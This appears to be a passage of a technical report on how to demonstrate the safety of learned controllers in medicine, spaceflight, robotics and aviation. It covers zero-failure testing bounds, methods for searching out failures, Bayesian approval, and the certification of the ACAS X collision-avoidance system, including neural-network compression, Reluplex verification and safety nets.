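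Much of the guidance concerns failures outside the control algorithm, such as a sensor that drifts or falls off, a blocked pump, or a dropped connection. The FDA wants manufacturers to assess these hazards and show that the control loop stays stable across the range of patients who will use it. It also recommends that the device switch to a safer fallback mode when it can no longer control treatment reliably, and that manufacturers study whether users notice a problem and can take over. Manufacturers may use simulated patients in the testing if they can justify the simulations' credibility for that purpose.

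Automatic insulin controllers have had their own regulatory category since 2019. Manufacturers must provide clinical data that represent the intended users, show that the controller communicates reliably and securely with the pump and sensor, and keep records of its operation. Control-IQ, a commercial system developed from UVA's research, has FDA approval for people with type 1 diabetes aged 2 and over. The simulator helped bring this research to human trials, but approval for home use depended on results from patients.

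The fallback requirement is easier to meet for insulin than for sepsis. If an insulin controller loses its sensor, the pump can return to a preset background rate and sound an alarm, and most patients will be safe for some hours. A patient in septic shock may have no safe default, because holding the vasopressor dose constant, raising it or stopping it can each be fatal.

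## How many failure-free tests are enough

The neural network that dosed insulin for 15 adults at the University of Virginia ran for 300 hours without a serious adverse event. A controller that caused one such event every 100 hours, on average, would still have about a one in twenty chance of the same record. A clean record can be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but halving that limit takes twice as much failure-free testing, so very low failure rates are extremely hard to demonstrate.

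### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an agent has the same unknown probability p of failing each test, and the result of one test does not affect the next. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value that survives satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is a 95 per cent confidence limit because an agent with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5 per cent of the time.

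| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% (3 in a million) |

A single failure in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The tests must also be independent. A frozen, deterministic policy gives the same result every time in the same simulated situation, so a thousand repeats of one run count as one test. The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions the testers sampled. In *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026), a policy landed a simulated rocket successfully in 96.7 per cent of runs overall, with 98.8 per cent success in the calmest conditions and 88.1 per cent in the most severe. If a different agent made 300 clean landings, 15 of them in severe weather, its overall failure rate would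 probably be below 1 per cent, but its failure rate in severe weather could be as high as 18 per cent.

### A billion hours

For an agent that works continuously, the same argument gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/T per hour after T hours without a failure. Showing that an agent meets civil aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would therefore take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years.

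Two papers published in 1993 made this problem well known. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It calculates that testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

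They also examined ways to shorten the testing. Engineers can record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extrapolate. For one program, this implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Alternatively, separate teams can write three versions of a program that vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separately trained policies could also fail together, especially if they learned in the same simulator.

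Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that make decisions rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. They dismissed it because flight-control software makes ten or more decisions a second, but an insulin controller makes only one every five minutes. If a simulator needs a tenth of a second per decision, the average wait for one failure under their formula is 380 years on a single processor, or less than five months on 1,000.

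Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief updated by evidence, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They showed that, for an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program, t₀ hours without failure give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) that it will survive another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give the program an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of surviving another 9,000.

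Fixing a failure may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident in a fix except another long run without failures. The problem is worse for a neural network than for ordinary code, because retraining can change every parameter. A developer who retrains a policy after a crash in strong wind cannot assume that it handles calm air as well as before.

Both papers concluded that testing alone cannot show reliability at this level. Littlewood and Strigini added that good development practice, mathematical proofs and a successful track record would help, but not enough to show it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also accepts that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, though it highly recommends such testing for the most critical software.

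Engineers can respond by demanding less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidelines under which a safety assessment may never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If the plant must be more reliable than that, it needs separate protection. Bishop argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that other safeguards stop some failures from becoming accidents, and that operators correct faults once they appear. This is a good reason not to require every component to have no more than one failure per billion hours. It doesn't help when the agent's mistake leads directly to a crash, or when even the first failure is unacceptable.

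### What simulated hours can and cannot add

Simulation now supplies more test hours than were possible in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this when they returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But they pointed out that when test hours are plentiful, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each run passed, can be trusted. An oracle that checks the distance between two aircraft only every six seconds can miss a brief conflict in every one of a million runs.

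The largest doubt is whether the simulator matches reality. Imagine running each test situation twice, once in the simulator and once for real. A real failure either also occurs in the simulator or it doesn't, so:

p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + d

Here d is the probability that a situation ends safely in the simulator but in failure in reality. A million clean simulated runs limit p(simulated) to about 3 in a million, but measuring d takes real runs. Suppose the testers carry out 300, and every one ends safely both in reality and in the simulator. By the zero-failure bound, d could still be as high as 1 per cent. Adding the two limits gives 1.0003 per cent for the real failure rate, so the million simulated runs have not improved on the 1 per cent limit that the 300 real runs give on their own.

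Validating the simulator can make a small d more plausible, but only for the conditions tested, which may not include the one situation in 10,000 that causes accidents. Testers would need about three million real runs to show by direct comparison that d is below one in a million, and that many runs would make the simulator largely unnecessary.

Simulation is much more useful for finding failures. A simulated crash gives engineers a specific situation to investigate, and a few real tests or a closer look at the physics can often show whether the crash could really happen.

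### Searching for failures

Random simulation finds few failures in a good agent. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. On average, testers would need about 2,800 random runs to see one failure and 280,000 to collect 100. Three families of methods find failures more efficiently.

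**Importance sampling** makes dangerous situations more common in testing, then corrects for this by weighting the results. Researchers use the same kind of weights to evaluate sepsis policies from hospital records. Suppose a severe gust occurs in one landing out of 10,000, and the agent crashes in a tenth of these gusts but never otherwise. Its crash rate is one in 100,000, so random testing would need about 100,000 runs to produce one crash. A tester who puts a gust in half of 1,000 runs will see about 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight equal to the gust's real probability divided by its probability in the test, or 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

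To estimate the failure rate, the tester has to supply a simulator, a definition of failure, the real probability of each situation and a guess about which situations lead to failure. If real gusts are ten times as common as the tester assumed, the estimate will be ten times too low.

A bad guess about where failures lie can also ruin the estimate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against this by drawing a share α of the tests from the suspected danger zone and the rest from normal conditions. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). They prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most:

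Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Z is the weighted failure rate in N tests and V is the variance of the weighted results. In a simulated braking task with a true failure rate of 0.845 per cent, the error in this limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling. The gain was small on a simulated quadrotor. After a million runs, the limit was 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent for ordinary sampling and a true rate of about 1.37 per cent. The team's map of the danger zone had missed some of the failures.

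The formula also shows why finding no failures is weak evidence. If no test fails, Z and V are both zero and only the last term remains. With half the tests drawn from the danger zone and 95 per cent confidence, that term gives a limit of about 17/N, nearly six times the 3/n from plain random testing. Importance sampling improves the estimate when it finds failures.

**Adaptive stress testing** trains a second agent, the adversary, to make the first one fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) developed the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to search for the most likely path to a failure. The tester supplies a simulator containing the agent, a definition of failure, and a probability model for disturbances such as wind or sensor noise. At each step the adversary chooses a disturbance and receives more reward for likelier ones. It receives a penalty if the episode ends without a failure.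 The output is a set of failure scenarios with their estimated likelihoods. Favoring likely disturbances matters because almost any agent will fail if the adversary can do anything, such as make an oncoming car swerve into a driver's path at the last moment.

The adversary doesn't need access to the agent's internal workings. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) outlines a set-up for testing a new aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the adversary only chooses the seeds for the simulator's random number generators.

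*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The paper compares the method with random testing and with diffusion-based sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise patterns found so far.

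| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs ending in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Each search method had first used 1,000 runs for training. The 2,000 random runs without a collision put an upper bound of about 0.15 per cent on the collision rate under this noise model, which is compatible with the failures that the searches found. The 94.6 and 3.1 per cent figures do not estimate the truck's collision rate, because both methods deliberately choose harmful noise. The adversary's noise patterns were also much less likely than those from diffusion-based sampling, and most of its collisions followed a similar pattern.

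Diffusion-based sampling found nine collisions. Warner and colleagues classify four as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could, and the other five as planner failures. These five are probably the most valuable result of the experiment, since the truck's developers can replay and correct them.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026) applied the same idea to a simulated lander. An adversary limited to physically possible disturbances found weaknesses in the lander's policy that random disturbances had missed. Random sampling usually draws each disturbance independently, but real disturbances tend to persist or occur together.

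**Search-based testing** creates new test episodes by altering and combining old ones. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) presents STARLA, a method for testing agents trained by reinforcement learning. The tester gives STARLA the agent, a simulator, a definition of an unsafe state and a collection of past episodes. STARLA groups similar situations and trains a model to predict which episodes are likely to end badly. An evolutionary algorithm then keeps the most promising episodes, alters them, and joins the beginning of one to the end of another where their situations match. A spliced episode may be impossible, so the tester has to rerun it with the real agent. The output is a list of episodes in which the agent reaches an unsafe state. Zolfagharian distinguishes these from episodes with a low reward, since an agent can earn a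 high reward by ignoring a stop sign.

Neither adaptive stress testing nor search-based testing gives a failure rate. If either finds nothing, the tester cannot use the 3/n limit, because the runs were not independent samples of normal operation. The agent may be safe, or the search may have settled in the wrong region. In the truck experiment, changing one setting of the learning algorithm reduced the adversary's success from 96 per cent to 3 per cent, although the truck's software was the same. A tester could check the search by planting a known fault in the agent, but a search that finds it may still miss a different kind of fault.

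### Pairing simulated trials with real ones

Simulated runs can make a small set of real trials more informative about *average* performance. In 2023 Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a general method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of accurate measurements to correct a large number of cheap predictions. For a robot, the tester runs N simulated trials, plus n real trials that each have a matching simulation. The estimated real success rate is:

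(average of the N simulated results) + (average of real result − simulated result in the n pairs)

The second part corrects the simulator's bias. The variance of the estimate is roughly s²/N + v²/n, where s² is the variance of the simulated results and v² is the variance of the differences within pairs. If the simulator usually predicts the real result correctly, most differences are zero and v² is small.

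Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 per cent of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, the simulator wrongly predicts success eight times and wrongly predicts failure twice. It therefore overstates the success rate by 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 84 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6.1 points. Using only the 100 real trials, the margin would be about 7.2 points, and the tester would need about 138 real trials to match the combined estimate. SureSim, a 2025 framework for evaluating robot arms, uses this method and reports a similar reduction in real trials, of 20 to 25 per cent. A poor simulator can make the estimate less precise than one from real trials alone. With 20 disagreements instead of ten, the variance of the paired differences, v², would exceed the variance of the real results. Later versions of the method therefore give the simulator less weight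 when it predicts badly.

The method helps little with rare catastrophes. If 300 real trials and their matching simulations all end safely, every difference is zero, and the formula estimates that the real failure rate equals the simulated one, with almost no margin of error. That margin is misleadingly small, because the zero-failure bound still allows up to 1 per cent of situations to end safely in simulation but not in reality. The method can correct for these disagreements only if they appear in the trials, and they are as rare as the catastrophes themselves.

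### Adding prior evidence

Testers usually know how the developers trained the agent, what errors the developers looked for, and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with test results, but the number of failure-free tests needed can depend heavily on how testers express the evidence as a prior probability distribution.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, apply a simple Bayesian test to simulated landings. A landing counts as safe only if the vehicle meets limits on position, speed and pitch and touches down on both legs. Before testing, they treat every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After each landing, they calculate the probability that the true success rate is at least 95 per cent. They approve the controller if this probability reaches 95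 per cent, reject it if it falls to 5 per cent, and otherwise continue testing, up to 100 landings. By this calculation, ten successes out of ten give a probability of only 43 per cent, while 200 out of 200 give more than 99.99 per cent.

They applied the rule to 12 controllers, saved at different stages of training. It rejected nine, mostly after about 30 landings, left two undecided, and approved one. Longer training did not reliably help: the version saved after seven million steps was undecided, but those saved after eight and nine million were rejected. (The paper reports the approval after 74 landings, which is hard to reconcile with its stated settings. They allow approval after 58 straight successes, or after 92 landings with one failure, but at no point in between.)

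A 95 per cent success rate would permit one unsafe landing in twenty, so the threshold only illustrates the method. Testing many controllers also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A controller with a true success rate of 94 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance of landing safely 58 times in a row. With twelve such controllers, the chance that at least one does so is more than a quarter. Testers who try many versions should therefore test the chosen one again from the beginning.

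The assumption that all success rates are equally likely is also strange for a trained agent, because it implies an even chance that the agent fails more than half the time. **Conservative Bayesian inference**, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, requires only a limited statement of prior belief, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the agent fails in at most one in 10,000 missions." The assessor then uses whichever prior belief consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

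Write θ for the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and suppose the assessor wants to claim that it is at most b, a less demanding figure. In the worst case, an agent that meets the target fails at exactly the rate ε, and one that misses it fails at a rate just above b. This makes the clean record as uninformative as possible. After n missions without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least:

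θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, ε = 1/10,000 and b = 1/1,000, the assessor reaches 99 per cent confidence after about 2,660 failure-free missions. The zero-failure bound requires about 4,600 at the same confidence level, so the prior evidence reduces the testing needed by about 40 per cent.

The saving is too small to help at aviation's most demanding level. Suppose the assessor starts 90 per cent confident that an agent fails at most once in ten billion hours, and wants 99 per cent confidence that it fails at most once in a billion. The assessor would still need about 2.7 billion failure-free hours. A million would raise the confidence only from 90 per cent to 90.01 per cent, so nearly all of that confidence would still come from the prior.

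The assessor must justify θ with evidence that is relevant to this agent and separate from the tests, or the same evidence counts twice. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows that even a perfect track record supports only limited confidence. If a development method has produced n ultra-reliable products in n attempts, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten would support a θ of about 92 per cent. No method of training neural policies has a record of ten products with proven reliability at this level, so an assessor who claims a θ of 90 per cent would be relying mostly on judgement.

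In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that good development practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it fails at some particular low rate. This argument is natural for a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code, but much less plausible for a neural network, whose developers expect some errors and usually can't list the situations in which they occur.

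### Probabilistic certificates for learned policies

The zero-failure bound gives one figure for a whole mixture of situations, but an operator would also like to know in which situations the agent is safe. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) try to identify these with barrier certificates, which are functions that are positive in situations from which the agent should stay safe and negative elsewhere. Engineers traditionally use the system's equations to prove that such a function is correct. Prashant and Easwaran instead fit it to sampled runs, so their guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

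The researchers run the trained policy 1,000 times and label each run safe or unsafe. A second neural network compresses each situation into a short list of numbers, and they fit two boundaries around the safe region, one strict and one generous. The number of runs that break the safety rule then gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The policy's safety is uncertain in situations between the two boundaries, so they train the policy further on starting points that lead there.

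| Simulated task | Violation probability after initial training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (walking on four legs) | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% |

The extra training clearly narrowed the range, and on Ant it did so more than any alternative tested. But even the best result allows a violation in at least one run in ten. Fitting a boundary also loosens the limit that a given number of runs can support. With 1,000 clean runs and 99.9 per cent confidence, the ordinary zero-failure limit is 0.7 per cent. Under the theorem that Prashant and Easwaran use, it rises to about 2 per cent for a boundary with ten adjustable numbers, because the same runs are used both to fit the boundary and to test it. The guarantee also assumes that the sampled runs represent the conditions of deployment, so it applies to a real robot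 only as far as the simulator is accurate.

### Qualification by perturbation

Another approach is to make conditions steadily worse and record where the agent begins to fail. A group led by Michigan Technological University, with US Army researchers, has built a seven-step procedure around this idea, described in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025). The developers state the requirements, build the simulation, define rewards and safety rules, train the agent, evaluate it, compare and qualify the candidates, and put the chosen one into use, which generates new requirements.

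The evaluation step relies on a hazard analysis that *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail. The testers divide a mission into phases because they cannot divide the network itself into parts with separate functions. For a delivery drone, the phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. In each phase, they look for unsafe actions, such as turning too late, and then vary the conditions over a grid, including wind from 0 to 40 miles per hour, blockage of up to half the sensor's field of view, and sensor delays of up to five frames.

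In the 2025 demonstration, a simulated drone had to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. It succeeded in 100 per cent of runs in baseline conditions, 90 per cent with a new type of obstacle and 55 per cent in heavy wind. After the team added wind to the training, success in wind rose to 95 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) reports that combined disturbances raised the failure rates of conventionally trained agents by up to 60 per cent.

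These tests reveal weaknesses that an average over mild conditions would hide, and they help to define the conditions under which the agent may operate, such as a maximum wind speed for flights. The tests are much weaker evidence that the agent is safe within those conditions. The presentation does not give the number of runs, but if each figure came from 20, the perfect baseline record would still be consistent with a failure rate of 14 per cent. A grid can also miss failures between its points or under disturbances that nobody included, and the *RL-STPA* paper acknowledges that the method gives no formal guarantee. The 95 per cent success rate in wind came from a retrained policy, which would have to repeat the other tests.

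## Aircraft collision avoidance: a computed policy that was certified

Regulators have accepted the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) for use on airliners. It tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes dangerously close. A computer derived this advice by optimising it against a model of how aircraft move when they meet, so no engineer wrote it rule by rule. ACAS X is the closest precedent for an agent trained in simulation, although its developers used a method that leaves much more to inspect.

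### Why the rules needed replacing

The older system, TCAS II, is compulsory on large airliners worldwide as a backup for when controllers and pilots have both failed to keep aircraft apart. TCAS extends the two flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it compares a climb with a descent and picks whichever gives more separation. It then issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that the aircraft don't both climb.

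Aircraft do not always fly straight, and pilots do not always follow TCAS advisories, so the system needs many extra rules. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but a pilot in the first crew descended on a controller's instruction, while the second crew followed their advisory. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Changing the rules is slow. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* that version 7.1 made only a few changes and took nearly six years. They also report that more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts in US monitoring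 data occurred during normal operations.

### How the computer derives the advice

An early research version of ACAS X from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory uses the simplest form of the method. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next situation depend only on the present situation and the action taken.

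Five quantities describe the situation, or state: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the advisory in force, including the seconds left until the pilot responds. Dividing these into steps (100 feet for altitude, one second for time) gives a grid of 8.7 million states. In each state, the system can issue no advisory, advise a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, or strengthen or reverse an earlier advisory.

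In the model, a pilot responds five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. An aircraft that is not following an advisory accelerates up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared.

The developers then put a cost on each outcome:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
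| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

A near mid-air collision normally means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With these costs, preventing one is worth issuing up to 100 advisories. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", and later versions needed costs chosen much more carefully.

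The computer finds the cheapest action in every state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of closest approach. At that moment the cost is 1 if the aircraft are too close and 0 if they are not. For a state s with k seconds left, the lowest expected cost is:

J_k(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J_{k−1}(s′)]

C is the immediate cost of action a, and T is the probability that it leads to state s′ one second later. Because J_{k−1} is already known, the computer only has to calculate one second ahead.

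Suppose the aircraft have a 30 per cent chance of being on converging paths a second from now, whatever the advice, because the pilot will not have reacted yet.

| Action now | Immediate cost | Later cost if converging (30%) | Later cost if diverging (70%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisory | −0.0001 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.0156 |
| Descend | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0137 |

Descending has the lower total penalty, because a pilot who has already heard the advisory will react sooner if the paths converge. The computer stores the penalties for both actions and uses the lower one, 0.0137, when it works out the values for one second earlier.

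In one simulated encounter from the 2011 report, the intruder was climbing at about 1,100 feet per minute. The expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb, so the system advised a descent. It strengthened the advisory eight seconds later, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS advised a climb and reversed it ten seconds later, and the vertical separation was only 94 feet.

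Computing the whole table took less than a minute on one processor core. In flight, the system looks up the costs and interpolates between grid points. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages the costs over all the states the aircraft might be in, weighting each state by its probability. A small chance of being in a dangerous state can therefore change the advice.

MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, calls this use of dynamic programming machine learning, but the method differs from RL in ways that matter for approval. An RL agent learns from the situations it meets in training, whereas dynamic programming uses written-down probabilities and covers every state on the grid. The same model and costs always produce the same table, which is optimal for the gridded model.

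### Finding faults in an optimal table

A policy that is optimal in the model can still perform badly in flight. The developers plotted the advice for slices of the grid and found that an early version of the table never issued a first advisory in the last five seconds before closest approach. The model assumed that pilots always took five seconds to react, so a later advisory was penalized and could not help. Some real pilots react faster, and a late advisory might save them. The developers corrected the model by giving pilots a range of reaction times. An RL agent trained in the original model could have learned the same flaw, but it would have been harder to see in a plot of the whole policy.

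The table also delayed the advisory when the intruder was at almost the same altitude. This surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years, but it turned out to be sensible, because waiting gives the system time to determine whether the intruder will pass above or below before it selects a direction.

A table can also be checked much more completely than random testing allows. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used dynamic programming again to calculate the probability of a near collision from all 8.7 million states, which took eight seconds. Simulating each state for just one minute would have taken 17 years. The results do not guarantee safety. In the early model, aircraft already on a collision course with less than five seconds left will collide whatever the advice, so the system has to alert earlier, which causes more unnecessary alerts. When the aircraft moved more erratically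 than the table assumed, states with more time left also became dangerous.

These calculations depend on a model of aircraft motion, so the developers tested the table in a second model, built from nine months of US radar recordings. This encounter model uses linked probability tables to generate realistic combinations of airspace, aircraft type, speed and acceleration, and to vary each aircraft's turns and climbs over time. In a million simulated encounters, near collisions occurred in 0.09 per cent with the optimised table and 1.13 per cent with TCAS, with about the same number of alerts. About 93 per cent of the encounters triggered an alert, so these rates are far higher than in ordinary traffic. This test provides much better evidence than one in the model used for optimisation, although the same laboratory built both models.

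### Tuning against real traffic

Holland and colleagues report that the team then adjusted the costs in nine rounds over fifteen months. The team checked safety by running millions of encounters from the radar-based model, and checked for unnecessary alerts by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports.

In the first round, the optimised policy reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The optimisation had worked correctly, but the penalty set for reversals was too low. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite.

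By the ninth round, the results compared with TCAS were:

| Measure | ACAS X, 2013 version |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.48%, against 3.60% for TCAS |
| Part of the risk ratio caused by the system's own advice | 0.81%, against 1.62% |
| All alerts | 50% or 59% fewer (the paper gives both figures) |
| Disruptive climb and descend advisories | 28% fewer |
| Advisories to cross the intruder's altitude | 53% fewer |
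| Strengthened advisories | 6% more |

The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. For every 1,000 near collisions that would occur without a system, there would be about 36 with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. These figures assume a standard pilot response, and the ACAS X figure is for a version earlier than the certified one.

The reduction in alerts is probably somewhat overstated. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the recorded encounters were ones in which TCAS had alerted. Replaying them shows which alerts ACAS X would remove, but not which it would add where TCAS had stayed silent. The 2012 version issued over a third more alerts than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. The developers created a separate table for that procedure.

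### Flight tests, standards and present status

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) scheduled the first flight test for August 2013. The test was to cover twelve kinds of encounter, using the existing TCAS sensors and replacing only the logic, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the new table. A few dozen staged encounters can show whether the hardware behaves as the simulations predict and whether crews find the advice acceptable, but they are too few to measure a risk ratio of 1.5 per cent.

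The avionics standards bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, published standards for the airliner version in October 2018 and for a version for uncrewed aircraft in December 2020. A table makes standardisation easier because authorities can approve one set of numbers for all manufacturers, who then write only a short program to look them up and check it against test encounters.

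EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023) proposed introducing the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in European airspace. A later guide from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, lists ACAS Xa/Xo and TCAS II version 7.1 as the only systems that meet Europe's requirement to carry collision avoidance.

| Variant | Intended use | Status |
|---|---|---|
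| Xa | Large airliners | Standard published in 2018; accepted in Europe |
| Xo | Special procedures, such as parallel approaches | Shares Xa's standard and acceptance |
| Xu | Large uncrewed aircraft | Standard published in 2020; not approved in Europe at the time of the guide |
| sXu | Small uncrewed aircraft | Not approved in Europe at the time of the guide |
| Xr | Helicopters and urban air mobility | Not approved in Europe at the time of the guide |
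| Xp | Light aircraft and helicopters | Planned in 2013; absent from MGHPCC's list of variants |

### Squeezing the table into a neural network

ACAS Xu advises turns as well as climbs and descents, so its table must also cover the intruder's direction, heading and speed. Each added quantity multiplies the number of states. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full output of the optimisation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after researchers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it exceeded 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory.

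Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. The networks are much smaller than the table, but they sometimes give different advice, and a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder.

In 2017 a team that included some of the ACAS X researchers introduced Reluplex, a program for proving statements about neural networks. The user specifies a range of inputs and a forbidden output. The program either finds an input in that range that produces the forbidden output or proves that none exists. A typical statement might be that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Unlike testing, a proof covers every input in the range, including those between grid points.

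The team applied Reluplex to ten such properties of early ACAS Xu networks. This showed that proofs about useful neural networks were possible, but proving such a property rules out only one type of bad advice in one region. It does not show that the network agrees with the table elsewhere, or that a sequence of advisories keeps the aircraft apart when sensors are noisy and pilots are slow. Computing time also grew exponentially with network size. Christensen and colleagues cite a later comparison of verification tools, which found that none was both complete and able to handle large networks.

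### Safety nets

A safety net avoids having to prove that the network is right. The developers run the network at every grid point, compare its advice with the table's, and store the table's advice wherever the two differ. In flight, the system uses the stored advice if the current situation is among these exceptions, and the network's advice otherwise. The combination agrees with the table at every grid point however poor the network is, although a worse network needs a longer list of exceptions.

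Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one horizontal (HCAS) and one vertical (VCAS).

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The VCAS networks alone are nearly 98 per cent accurate, but they would give the wrong advice at about 800,000 grid points.

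The guarantee does not fully cover situations between the grid points. The safety net rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point, while the original system interpolates between several, so the two can give different advice in the same situation. An earlier safety net from 2021 verified whole regions instead of single points, but only for the moment of closest approach and fixed aircraft speeds.

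The experiment is also weak evidence that networks save memory. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB needed for a much larger ACAS X table. But since their system rounds to grid points and reports only the best advisory, a plain list with one byte per grid point would give the same advisories in about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets take up. Compression would matter more at full scale, where they estimate over a billion states for each part of ACAS Xu, but they expect a full-scale safety net to be considerably larger too.

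### Covering the whole input space

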